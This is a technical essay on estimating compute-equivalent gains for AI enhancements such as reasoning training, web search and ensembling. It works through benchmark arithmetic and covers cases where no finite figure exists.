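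Ord also cites two estimates, one of them from Jones's work on Hex, that a thousandfold increase in inference compute is worth about a hundredfold increase in training compute. At that rate, making answers thirty times as long would be worth a 30^(2/3)-fold, or about tenfold, increase in training compute, enough to account for all of Epoch AI's central estimate. At the rate Jones measured on the 9×9 board, it would be worth an 18-fold increase. The rate may differ between board games and language models, so the match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that a reasoning model's CEG of 10 largely reflects how long it thinks.

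More reinforcement learning seems to raise the CEG only slowly. OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3 show scores on the AIME rising from about 26% to 88% as the compute for reinforcement learning grew 10,000-fold. Ord infers that a tenfold increase in this compute improves scores about as much as letting the model think three times as long. At the rate above, that is equivalent to roughly doubling pretraining compute. The first reasoning models needed little extra compute for their gains because they started from almost no reinforcement learning. Their total training compute was perhaps 1.01 times that of the base model.

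According to a chart from its developer, xAI, Grok 4 used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. An enhancement that doubles training compute no longer fits the assumption that its own compute is negligible. For such a model, dividing by pretraining compute alone makes the CEG twice what it would be if all training compute were counted.

### A controlled experiment in chess

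Nearly all of these uncertainties come from having to study models that companies built for other purposes. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided them by training small language models to play chess, so they could vary pretraining and reinforcement learning separately.

They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games. They then fine-tuned models on synthetic reasoning traces, which list several possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on puzzles, where a model earns a reward only if it finds every correct move. The main experiment has 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, at four model sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters.

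Reinforcement learning raised pass@1, the share of puzzles a model solves in a single attempt, in all the runs, and the score kept rising with further training. It did much less for pass@16, the share solved at least once in sixteen attempts. For the larger models, pass@16 stayed almost flat and sometimes fell slightly, and spending the same compute on more pretraining often did better. A CEG for reinforcement learning would therefore be well above 1 on pass@1 but close to 1 on pass@16. Published CEGs for reasoning models use something like pass@1, so they partly measure greater reliability on problems the model could already solve occasionally.

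Reliability can't explain all of the gain, though. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes made correct moves more likely when the fine-tuned model had given them a probability below 5%, while on others it reinforced a wrong move that the model already favoured. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), another controlled study, found real gains even at 128 attempts, but only where pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were at the edge of the model's ability.

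Estimating a CEG for the chess models raises the question of whether more pretraining alone ever reaches the scores that follow reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues plot the scores of their pretrained-only models but don't say whether any of them reaches that level. The closest numerical comparison is with models that had the fine-tuning but not the reinforcement learning. Their scores appear in pavelslab-nyu's *Chess-SFT-Models*, the group's public release. The best of these models, with 680 million parameters, solves 44.2% of puzzles in one attempt.

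Shen and colleagues estimate how high the 20-million-parameter models would score with unlimited reinforcement learning. These ceilings range from 12% to 47% and are higher for models with better pretraining. Larger models without reinforcement learning easily exceed the lower ceilings, but none reaches the highest, even with 20 times the pretraining compute of any 20-million-parameter model. That would suggest a CEG of more than 20 for the model with the highest ceiling. The comparison is loose because the ceilings are themselves extrapolations, the baseline models have already learned from reasoning traces, and the two sets of puzzles may not be identical.

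The release also shows why the definition of a CEG insists on efficient training. All four of these models took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to pretrain:

| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Puzzles solved in one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 53 billion | 10.6% |
| 50 million | 23 billion | 20.1% |
| 200 million | 5.3 billion | 30.3% |
| 680 million | 1.6 billion | 28.8% |

A baseline family of only 20-million-parameter models would give absurd results. Their score rises by 3.6 points, from 7.0% to 10.6%, when the pretraining text grows tenfold. A straight line at that slope reaches 47% after another ten orders of magnitude, but a 680-million-parameter model comes within three points of 47% with 20 times the compute.

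Shen and colleagues also found that models pretrained on more text improved faster under reinforcement learning. The best share of total compute to use for reinforcement learning rose with the budget, from 5% to 32% for the smallest of the four model sizes. A language model with 1 billion parameters, trained on mathematical text, also improved faster after longer pretraining. If this holds for large models, the gain from reasoning training changes with scale, and a CEG measured on GPT-4o may not apply to its successors. Shen and colleagues caution that their numbers describe a controlled setting and are not quantitative predictions for language models.

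### GPT-6 Astra and a score of 96%

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 96% on GPQA Diamond. None of the plain models in the baselines above scores close to that, but we can still use each baseline to estimate how much pretraining compute a plain model would need to match it.

| Baseline curve for GPQA Diamond | Compute at 96% (own calculation) |
|---|---|
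| Straight line through GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, compute ratio of 10 | 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Straight line, 12 points per tenfold increase, through Llama 3.1-405B | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Logistic through GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, compute ratio of 10 | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Straight line, 12 points per tenfold increase, through GPT-4 | 4 × 10³⁰ |
| Logistic, at most 12 points per tenfold increase, through Llama 3.1-405B | 1 × 10³² |

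The two models that anchor the shallower lines come from Epoch AI's table, which lists Llama 3.1-405B at 51% with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and GPT-4 at 33% with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The five estimates span a factor of about 20,000, and even the lowest is 30 times the estimate for GPT-4.5. The logistic curves assume a ceiling of 100%. If it were a few percentage points lower, they would give a far larger figure or none.

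Converting these numbers to CEGs requires the compute of the model underneath Astra, which OpenAI has not published. The lowest figure in the table would give a CEG of 60 if that model took 10²⁶ FLOP, or 6 if it took 10²⁷ FLOP.

Publishing the compute would make it possible to calculate the ratio, but the ratio would not measure the effect of reasoning training alone. All these baselines are models from early 2025 or before, so it would also include every improvement in data and pretraining methods since then. Isolating reasoning training would require the scores and compute of plain models that OpenAI trained at several scales, with the same methods as Astra's base but without reasoning data.

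## When no finite figure exists

Every CEG comes from solving f(C′) = p∗, but this equation sometimes has no solution. The baseline may be flat, level off below the enhanced score, or fall as compute grows. Plain models may also be unable to do the task at all, which leaves no baseline to extend.

### A flat baseline

OpenAI released BrowseComp in April 2025 to test how well AI agents find obscure information on the web. It has 1,266 questions with short, stable answers that are hard to find but easy to check (InfoQ, *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research*). *BrowseMaster* (Pang, Tang et al., 2025) lists scores of 0.6% for GPT-4o and 51.5% for Deep Research, OpenAI's agent for long web searches. The usual figure for GPT-4.5 is 0.9%, and Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark* describes both plain models' scores as near zero.

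GPT-4.5 is therefore 0.3 points ahead of GPT-4o, and Deep Research is 50.9 points ahead. Call the distance between the two plain models on the logarithmic compute axis one step. A straight line then puts Deep Research's score 50.9/0.3, or about 170, steps above GPT-4o. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the log-odds of the three scores are −5.11, −4.70 and 0.06, which gives about 13 steps. GPT-4.5 took perhaps five to ten times as much compute as GPT-4o, so the implied multiples of GPT-4o's compute are:

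| Curve (own calculation) | Steps above GPT-4o | If a step is fivefold | If a step is tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 170 | 10¹¹⁹ | 10¹⁷⁰ |
| Logistic | 13 | 700 million | 4.5 trillion |

These figures all divide by a difference of 0.3 points, so a better curve would not make them reliable. On 1,266 questions, that difference is about 11 correct answers against 8. If the two models were equally good, 19 correct answers would split at least this unevenly about 65% of the time. The difference has a standard error of 0.34 points, so the slope can't be distinguished from zero and Fieller's interval has no upper limit.

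For a lead of 0.3 points to be two standard errors above zero, BrowseComp would need about 6,400 questions.

OpenAI's question writers also made the baseline flat by design. InfoQ reports that they kept only questions that GPT-4o, o1 and an early version of Deep Research could not solve. If they did not also test the questions on GPT-4.5, that alone could explain its slightly higher score. The slope might then reflect how they selected questions rather than compute.

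The much higher scores of newer agents don't solve this problem. Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* leaderboard lists 90.1% for GPT-5.5 Pro, as reported by OpenAI. That is about 300 steps above GPT-4o on the straight line and 18 on the logistic curve, but both numbers still depend on a lead of about three questions.

Other hard benchmarks have a similar problem. In OpenAI's *Introducing deep research*, the model behind Deep Research scores 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of over 3,000 expert-level questions. Three plain models from different developers, GPT-4o, Grok-2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score 3.3%, 3.8% and 4.3%. Such small differences between developers' models are weak evidence about the effect of compute.

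Partial credit can sometimes reveal a usable slope when baseline success rates are nearly flat. *BrowseComp-V³* (2026), a related benchmark that includes images, reports both a success rate and a process score, which gives credit for intermediate steps. Without tools, GPT-4o succeeds on 2.7% of questions and has a process score of 11%, while GPT-5.2 succeeds on 6.0% and has a process score of 25%. GPT-5.2-Thinking with tools succeeds on 39% and has a process score of 66%. On a straight line, its lead over GPT-5.2 without tools is ten times the gap between the two tool-free models by success rate, but only about three times that gap by process score. Nobody can convert these multiples into a CEG without compute figures for both tool-free models, but researchers could at least hope to check the shorter extrapolation.

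### A baseline that levels off too low

A baseline can rise steadily and still level off below the enhanced score. Benchmark scores rarely establish that it will, because the ceiling of a fitted sigmoid is uncertain unless some model has come close to it. The same is true of reinforcement learning curves. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits pass rates with a sigmoid whose ceiling, the level it approaches at very high compute, is one of the fitted parameters.

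The clearest case comes from pretraining loss, where lower is better. Kim, Kotha and colleagues, in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, asked how low the loss can go when compute is unlimited but text is not. They gave every model the same 200 million tokens of web text. With the standard recipe, which repeats the text and enlarges the model, the loss eventually rose because the models overfitted, and the best they could reach was 3.75. They then tuned each model's weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, and found that the best setting for their largest models was 30 times the usual one. With this "regularized" recipe, the loss fell smoothly with size:

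loss = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. However large N becomes, the loss stays above 3.43. The size of single model needed to match a given loss grows without limit as the loss approaches that value:

| Loss to match | Parameters needed (own calculation) | Multiple of a 300-million-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 3.50 | 720 million | 2.4 |
| 3.44 | 4.8 billion | 16 |
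| 3.431 | 46 billion | 150 |
| 3.42 | no solution | no solution |

The enhancement here is ensembling. Kim and colleagues trained several 300-million-parameter models that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the training text, then averaged their outputs. The loss approached 3.34 as they added models. An ensemble of three already had a loss below 3.43, so no single model of any size trained with the regularized recipe should match it.

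We test for a plateau by comparing the gap between the enhanced score and the asymptote with the asymptote's uncertainty. Repeating the fit with three random seeds moved the asymptotes by at most 0.02, while the single-model and ensemble asymptotes differ by 0.09. The three-member ensemble is harder to judge because the fitted curves place it very close to 3.43.

A larger ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained gives firmer evidence. They also express each loss as the amount of text the standard recipe would need to reach it. By this measure, the asymptote for single models corresponds to 2.29 times the text, and an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models corresponds to 3.75 times. The asymptote is extrapolated from four model sizes, but the extrapolation is short, since the formula puts the loss of the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, within 0.04 of the asymptote.

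A gain with no finite value in compute can therefore still have a modest value when measured in text, or in compute at a slightly worse score. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the CEG as a function that measures how much compute the better method saves at a performance level both methods reach. The function may be undefined where one method plateaus, which people describe informally as needing "infinite" compute.

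On the fitted curves, two 300-million-parameter models together reach a loss of about 3.47, and so does a single 1.4-billion-parameter model. Each small model trains on the text 16 times and the larger model 8 times, so the pair uses only about 14% less compute. The same enhancement has no finite CEG at a loss of 3.42, so an undefined CEG does not imply a large saving at a slightly higher loss.

### A falling baseline

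On Aqua, a set of algebra word problems, the fitted line sloped downwards and gave step-by-step prompting a CEG of 0.05. The formula did have a solution, but on the wrong side. The two models had 52 and 175 billion parameters, a ratio of 3.4, so the calculation was

CEG = 3.4^(−gain/drop)

where the gain is what the prompting added to the smaller model's score and the drop is how far the larger model fell below the smaller one. A CEG of 0.05 means that the gain was about 2.5 times the drop.

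When the larger model scores below the smaller one, this formula wrongly gives a lower CEG for a bigger improvement. If the prompting had helped twice as much, the CEG would have fallen from 0.05 to 0.05², or 0.0025. If the larger model had instead outscored the smaller one by the same margin, the CEG would have been 20. The CEG jumps from near zero to very large as the slope changes from negative to positive, so when the slope is close to zero, a small error in either plain score can determine which of the two a researcher reports.

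The test is whether the best score at or below each amount of compute keeps rising. A developer with a larger budget could always train a smaller model instead, so the best achievable score can't fall as the budget grows. If we replace the falling line on Aqua with this running maximum, the curve is flat from 52 billion parameters upwards. No compute in that range gives the enhanced score, so "no solution" is a more accurate result to report than 0.05.

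Davidson and colleagues suspect that the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) on Aqua would be even larger for bigger models, because the prompting helped the larger model more. But the two models' scores without the prompting don't provide a curve for converting that gain into compute.

A falling baseline may also be a sign of a training problem that developers can fix. Under Kim and colleagues' standard recipe, the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one, but after they retuned the training, the larger model did better. Retuning won't help on every benchmark, though. On questions that invite common misconceptions, a model that has learned more of its training text may repeat more of those misconceptions.

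### A task the plain model cannot do

A language model on its own only reads and writes text, so it can't operate laboratory equipment or play Minecraft without a program around it. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues give no CEG for many agent programs. They suggest using tasks on which plain models can compete, such as writing short programs, or comparing two agent programs on the same benchmark. To compare two agent programs, researchers would run the older one on models of several sizes and use those scores as the baseline. The resulting CEG would measure the newer program's improvement over the older one, not the value of being able to act.

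One can tell this failure from a flat baseline by checking whether any answer the plain model could write would earn credit. On BrowseComp it could, because the question writers chose answers that would not change over time, so a model could have memorised them. Pang and colleagues list 9.9% for o1 without browsing. Low scores alone don't show that a task is impossible. Weights & Biases reports that human trainers solved only 29.2% of the BrowseComp questions they attempted within two hours. But if a question is about an event after the training text ends, a plain model of any size can only guess, because it never saw the answer.

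The limit can also be computational. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) prove that, under a standard assumption, a large class of models cannot learn to do a particular task without a scaffold, a program that calls a model many times and keeps track of its answers.

The task is to decide whether any route leads from one place to another on a map of one-way streets. The scaffold asks the model only whether a particular street exists, which is a simple lookup. The scaffold keeps a list of the places it can reach and adds new ones until it reaches the destination or runs out. For a map with 100 places, this takes at most 10,000 questions. A model without the scaffold is given the whole map and must answer after a short chain of thought. The length of that chain may grow only with the logarithm of the input, so doubling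 the map adds only a few tokens.

The assumption is that some problems in the class NL lie outside the class TC⁰. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, even as the problem grows, provided that the circuits' size grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a Transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve any problem outside TC⁰. NL contains the problems that a machine with very little memory can solve if it is allowed to guess, and route finding is among the hardest of them. If the assumption holds, some problems in NL need more and more steps in sequence as they grow, and wider layers can't make up for that. Most researchers in the area believe the assumption, but nobody has proved it.

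If the assumption holds, no model with a fixed number of layers can find routes on all maps. Short chains of thought don't help, because there are so few of them that a circuit with two more layers can check them all in parallel.

This still doesn't show that a CEG is undefined on a real benchmark. The theorem shows that the model must fail on some maps, but a CEG depends on the share of questions a model gets right, and a model might fail only on rare maps. The theorem also concerns maps of unlimited size. A benchmark has a largest question, and for questions up to a given size, a large enough model can represent all the answers, though training may not find that model. Developers usually add layers as they scale models up, and the theorem leaves open whether this would fix the failures. It also doesn't cover models that write long chains of thought, as reasoning models do.

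In experiments by Gai and colleagues, larger models did catch up with the scaffold. They trained student models on transcripts of the scaffold at work. In bracket-matching and a box-pushing puzzle, students the same size as the scaffold's model stayed behind the scaffold regardless of how much training or data they received. But the gap shrank as students grew to as much as 17 times that size, and sufficiently large ones overtook the scaffold. In a modular arithmetic task with 20 steps, a model trained to write out only the first few steps fell far behind the scaffold, while one trained to write out 19 or all 20 matched it.

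They found the same on competition mathematics. A scaffold that called a 1.7-billion-parameter model 85 times per problem solved 43.6% of the problems. A student of the same size levelled off near 36%, but one with 4 billion parameters, only 2.4 times as many, beat the scaffold. These students had learned from the scaffold's transcripts, so 2.4 isn't a CEG, but the result shows that a larger model can close a gap that looks permanent at a smaller size.

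### Finite compute without the text to train on

Some figures are finite on the curve but unattainable because not enough text exists. The straight line implied 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP for Minerva with voting. A training run that size would need 400 trillion tokens under the rule Davidson and colleagues use to balance tokens and compute. Llama 3.1-405B's size and compute imply that it was trained on about 16 trillion.

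The text shortage will probably get worse. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year while web text grows by 3%. Under the same rule, training with ten times the compute requires about 3.2 times the text. At those rates, compute would grow tenfold in 20 months, but web text would take 39 years to grow by a factor of 3.2.

Epoch AI calls training runs that need more text than exists fictional. It notes that developers could use synthetic text, but that this would probably change how scores scale. The original curve would then no longer describe a model that someone could build. If developers instead repeated the text they had, scores would follow a data-limited curve that levels off, like the one in Kim and colleagues' experiments. An enhanced score could then have a finite CEG on a curve that assumes unlimited fresh text, but no finite CEG on a curve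 for the text that exists.

However, a unit of measurement doesn't have to correspond to something anyone would build. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares modern methods with the LSTM, an older architecture that Transformers replaced. From small experiments, it estimates that progress up to 2023 produced a 3,360-fold efficiency gain at that year's compute budgets. Nobody would train an LSTM with thousands of times the compute of a leading 2023 model, but the estimate still helps divide the credit for progress.

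The division of the gain was also more stable than the total. When the researchers varied the difference in slope between the two architectures by 25% up or down, holding the curve fixed at a small scale they had measured, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, but most of the gain always came from the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training text. Their method also assumes that all architectures approach the same lowest possible loss, so a finite answer exists for any loss above it. Kim and colleagues fitted a separate asymptote for each recipe, so some of their comparisons have no finite answer.

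An unattainable CEG can be used to rank enhancements, as long as reasonable changes to the curve don't alter the ranking. Its size is much less reliable, because nobody can train the model that would check it. The figure is least useful in forecasts, because translating a CEG of a million into about ten years of compute growth assumes that developers could use all that compute as effectively as they use compute now, and they would not have enough text to do so.

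### Whether better data could lift the baseline

One objection applies to all of these cases except tasks that require action. A developer with more compute would train a larger model and also change the mix of text, perhaps by adding more mathematics or more of the obscure pages that BrowseComp's questions draw on. A baseline that looked flat could then start to rise.

Davidson and colleagues specify in a footnote that the additional compute goes into further training on the original pretraining distribution, not on a task-specific dataset. Some restriction is necessary because otherwise a developer could put BrowseComp's 1,266 answers into the training text, and a small unenhanced model would score nearly 100%. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) for browsing would then be far below 1 and would not measure how much browsing helps.

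But the restriction makes every result depend on the baseline, including the result that no solution exists. The standard recipe of Kim and colleagues never got below a loss of 3.75, so no amount of compute reaches 3.5 relative to that baseline. With more weight decay, a model of about 700 million parameters reaches 3.5. Finite CEGs also depend on the baseline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measures one sequence of improving models against three reference methods and gets sharply different rates of progress.

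"Undefined" should mean that the equation has no solution on a particular curve, for a stated recipe and training text. It doesn't mean that the enhancement is worth infinite compute, or that no pretrained model could reach the score. The claim has to be even weaker on BrowseComp, because we can't tell from the scores whether the baseline is flat or rises too slowly to detect.

A better baseline also must not depend on the enhancement being measured. Kim and colleagues trained a single 300-million-parameter model on text written by an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage and beat the 3.43 asymptote. It runs as an ordinary model, so in one sense the plain baseline can reach the score. But it learned from the ensemble's output, much as DeepSeek's V3 learned from a reasoning model. The result shows that a model of that size can hold the ability, but not whether pretraining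 could have produced it without the enhancement.

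## A web-search example from scores to reported figure

OpenAI's web-search version of GPT-4o correctly answers 90% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. GPT-4.5, which has no search but was trained with perhaps ten times the compute, correctly answers 62.5%. Estimating a CEG for search from these scores takes a few lines of arithmetic, but the result depends heavily on assumptions.

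The test comes from *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). Human trainers wrote its 4,326 questions, each of which has a single, indisputable answer, such as the name of the woman a particular linguist married in 1985. A second trainer answered each question independently, and the researchers kept only the questions where the two answers matched. A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

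OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) gives scores of 38.2% for GPT-4o and 62.5% for GPT-4.5, both without search. The 90% comes from OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025).

### From three scores to a multiplier

GPT-4o with search beats GPT-4.5, so the lower bound on its CEG is R, the ratio of GPT-4.5's training compute to GPT-4o's.

On a straight line, search adds 51.8 points and the step from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 adds 24.3, so

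CEG = R^(51.8/24.3) = R^2.13

On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the log-odds of the three scores are −0.481, 0.511 and 2.197, which gives

CEG = R^(2.678/0.992) = R^2.70

| Assumed R (the lower bound) | CEG, straight line (own calculation) | Extrapolated part | CEG, logistic (own calculation) | Extrapolated part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19 | 5 | 42 | 11 |
| 5 | 31 | 6 | 77 | 15 |
| 10 | 135 | 14 | 500 | 50 |
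| 27 | 1,100 | 42 | 7,300 | 270 |

Doubling R doubles the lower bound, but multiplies the straight-line estimate by 4.4 and the logistic one by 6.5. A claim that search is worth a "more than a hundredfold" increase in compute holds only if R is above 8.7 on the straight line, or above 5.5 on the logistic curve. Neither model's compute is disclosed, so the scores alone can't establish the claim.

### How well anyone knows the compute ratio

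In an analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimates GPT-4o's training compute at between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It has better evidence about GPT-4.5's hardware than about its FLOP, and estimates that training used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. These ranges span the 10th to 90th percentiles.

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its rated speed. Assuming OpenAI got 35% of that in practice, GPT-4.5 took between 1.1 × 10²⁶ and 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Pairing the opposite ends of the ranges gives an R from 2 to 50, but the errors in the estimates are unlikely to all push R in the same direction. Treating the three uncertain quantities as independent gives a central value of about 10 and an 80% range of about 4 to 27, which is why the table has those rows.

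A separate list of large models from Epoch AI has GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵. With these figures, R would be only 1.7, and the CEG would be about 3 on the line and 4 on the logistic curve. But Epoch AI inferred both figures from benchmark scores, using curves fitted to models with known compute. Using them here would be circular, because the slope of the baseline would then depend on Epoch AI's own fit of scores to compute. Epoch AI calls such estimates fairly speculative and finds that they differ from the true compute by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is larger than R.

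### What could be wrong with the curve

Sampling error is a small problem here. With 4,326 questions, each score has a standard error of less than one point, and GPT-4.5's lead of 24.3 points is far larger than that. On BrowseComp, the lead was 0.3 points. If R is exactly 10, the straight-line estimate of 135 has a 95% interval of roughly 95 to 190 from sampling error.

The larger problem is that we can't tell from two models which curve is right. GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, could serve as a third. Wei and colleagues report a score of 8.6% for it, and Epoch AI's spending analysis estimates its compute at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. If each model's compute is at the midpoint of its range, GPT-4o took about 7 times as much compute as GPT-4o mini, and GPT-4.5 took about 10 times as much as GPT-4o. A sigmoid with a floor of zero that passes through all three scores levels off near 66%,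 so a score of 90% has no finite CEG on that curve.

That result is as fragile as the others. If GPT-4o took 80 times the mini model's compute instead of 7 times, the logistic curve with a 100% ceiling would fit all three models and the estimate of 500 would stand. OpenAI may also have trained the mini model differently from the larger ones. The third point therefore doesn't settle the curve's shape, but it suggests that the straight line overestimates what more pretraining would achieve.

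Differences in post-training (everything developers do to a model after pretraining) can also distort the slope, most obviously by changing how willing a model is to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answers 28.9% of SimpleQA correctly and declines 35.0%, but it is right more often than GPT-4o on the questions it attempts (44.5% against 38.0%). In a baseline that mixed the two developers' models, points lost by declining to answer would therefore look like the result of less compute. The two OpenAI models at least don't differ in this way, since both answer almost every question.

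GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o may differ in more than compute. OpenAI describes GPT-4.5 as a step forward in "scaling up pre-training and post-training", and mentions innovations in architecture and optimisation. For a sense of scale, o1-preview scores 42.7%, 4.5 points more than GPT-4o, its presumed base. If 4.5 points of GPT-4.5's lead also came from something other than compute, the estimates at an R of 10 would rise from 135 to about 410 on the line and from 500 to about 2,100 on the logistic curve.

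Wei and colleagues' trainers kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong, and for most of the work all four came from versions of GPT-4. This probably lowered GPT-4o's score more than GPT-4.5's, which makes the baseline too steep and the CEG, again, too small.

### Wrong answer keys and missing facts

Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the questions, and the grader marked 94.4% of the answers correct. They checked the failures by hand and attributed about half to the grader or the trainer and the rest to faults in the data, such as two reputable sources that disagree about a date. They estimate that about 3% of the test is faulty. Lowering the ceiling to 97% raises the logistic estimate from 500 to about 800 at an R of 10.

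The share could be higher. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) built *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaner set of 1,000 questions from the original. When they checked sources against each other, they dropped 145 of the 1,218 remaining questions (12%), mostly because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed. They had already favoured questions that leading models got wrong, and bad answer keys are presumably common among those, so 12% is likely too high for the full test. If 12% did apply, the ceiling would be about 88%, and the logistic equation would have no solution at 90%.

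A search model can also beat such a ceiling, by finding the very page that the question writer used and repeating the writer's mistake.

Pretraining could in principle supply most of the facts, since Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions and Wei and colleagues required that each be answerable by the end of 2023. But not every page reaches a training set. Haas and colleagues removed 809 of 2,664 questions (30%) because the reference pages belonged to publishers who restrict crawling by Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. They note that information this obscure may exist on only a few websites.

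The best evidence on this point comes from Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, passages retrieved from various collections of text and tested it on SimpleQA:

| Text the model could search | SimpleQA score |
|---|---|
| Standard Wikipedia extract, November 2023 | 55.4% |
| Wikipedia, extracted with their own method, June 2025 | 69.0% |
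| The same, plus their other pretraining sources | 73.7% |
| The same Wikipedia text, plus the non-Wikipedia pages that the question writers cited | 85.2% |

Standard extracts often lose tables, bullet points and information boxes, along with the answers in them. Few of the cited pages outside Wikipedia appear in Common Crawl, the web archive behind much pretraining text. A plain model trained on such text might therefore level off well below 90% at any amount of compute. This suggests that part of the gap reflects which pages the developer collected, though the CEG formula converts that part into compute anyway. It doesn't prove this for GPT-4o, because OpenAI may have better text and a small model sometimes misses an answer in the text it is given.

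### Retrieval measured almost inside the range

Fang and colleagues also measured the benefit of retrieval on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and found it equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by about 5. They trained five models with one recipe, at about 20 tokens per parameter, and then let each model search the datasets used for pretraining. For the baseline, they fitted a sigmoid to the five models' scores without retrieval. They fixed its floor at 25%, the score from guessing among four options, and its ceiling at 94.07%, a figure from an earlier study of errors in MMLU.

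The last column below does without a curve and simply joins neighbouring plain models with straight segments.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Plain score | With retrieval | Published CEG | CEG from neighbouring models (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 × 10²¹ | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| 1.9 × 10²² | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| 7.0 × 10²² | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| 1.7 × 10²³ | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.2 | above the best plain model |
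| 7.3 × 10²³ | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.9 | above the best plain model |

Each of the three smaller models has a score between those of two larger plain models with known compute, and the two methods agree to within a factor of 1.5. The other two scores are higher than any plain model's, but the curve places the fourth at the compute of the largest model and the fifth at only 2.9 times that compute. In the SimpleQA estimate, with R between 5 and 10, the extrapolated factor ranges from 6 to 50.

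Fang and colleagues know the compute because they trained the models themselves, and the models don't differ in post-training. Missing facts are also much less of a concern, because the models search the same sources they learned from. A full search covers some text that the smaller models never saw, so Fang and colleagues repeated the test with a random subset about as large as each model's training text, and got similar MMLU scores. They found 14.1% of the MMLU questions in their data, but removing the documents that overlapped with the test made little difference to the gain.

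The figure still has limits. The CEG rises from 5.3 to 7.2 before it falls, and Fang and colleagues suggest that retrieval benefits from a better base model. The rise may only be noise, because the second model scores above the fitted curve and the formula includes that surplus in the gain from retrieval. Measuring from each model's own score instead gives 7.8, 4.9, 4.3, 4.0 and 4.0, values that fall and then level off (own calculation). Either way, the gain is smaller at larger scales, and GPT-4o probably took about 30 times as much compute as the largest model in the experiment.

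A CEG of 5 on MMLU is also consistent with one of 135 on SimpleQA, because SimpleQA asks for obscure facts that a search can return directly. Fang and colleagues report no CEG for SimpleQA, and Llama 3.1 8B scores 1.5% on it without retrieval, so a baseline of small models would be nearly flat.

### Three ways to report the SimpleQA result

The most cautious version that still contains a number gives the bound alone:

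With web search and training to use it, GPT-4o outscores GPT-4.5 on SimpleQA by 90% to 62.5%. The CEG of this enhancement therefore exceeds the ratio of the two models' training compute. OpenAI has not published that ratio, but outside estimates are about 10, with a plausible range of 4 to 27.

A lower bound of 4 is enough for a regulator deciding whether to test models with search switched on, because a model that gains even that much from search will look much weaker without it. The regulator can't use this or any other lower bound to rank search against another enhancement.

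A forecaster may need more than a bound, and can have a range:

The CEG lies between about 20 and 7,000. The low end assumes a straight line and a compute ratio of 4, while the high end assumes a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% and a compute ratio of 27. Each curve is fitted to two models. Extrapolation accounts for a factor of 5 at the low end and 270 at the high end.

If training compute grows fourfold a year, this range equals two to six and a half years of growth. If a conclusion holds at both ends, the range supports it. The range also helps in deciding what to find out next. For example, if OpenAI disclosed both models' compute and R turned out to be 10, the range would narrow to between 135 and 500, though a lower ceiling could still raise the top end.

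Sometimes it is better to give no figure:

Giving GPT-4o web search and training it to search raises its SimpleQA score from 38.2% to 90%. No CEG is given because two plain models aren't enough to determine the curve, and pretraining text may lack some of the answers.

A company deciding whether to pay for search needs only the gain in accuracy and the price, not a compute multiplier. In March 2025, OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o search started at $30 per thousand queries. At that price and one query per question, each additional correct answer costs about six cents, before the cost of tokens.

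The bound is the best of the three for a headline. The range represents the uncertainty fairly, but people who quote it will tend to give only one end and leave out the assumptions.

### Questions to ask about someone else's multiplier

1. Which model's compute is the denominator? GPT-4o mini with search scores 88%, so it beats GPT-4.5 too. At the midpoint of Epoch AI's estimates, its lower bound is about 70, against 10 for GPT-4o, although its score is two points lower.

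2. How much of the gain lies beyond any plain model? On SimpleQA it is 27.5 of the 51.8 points, or slightly over half.

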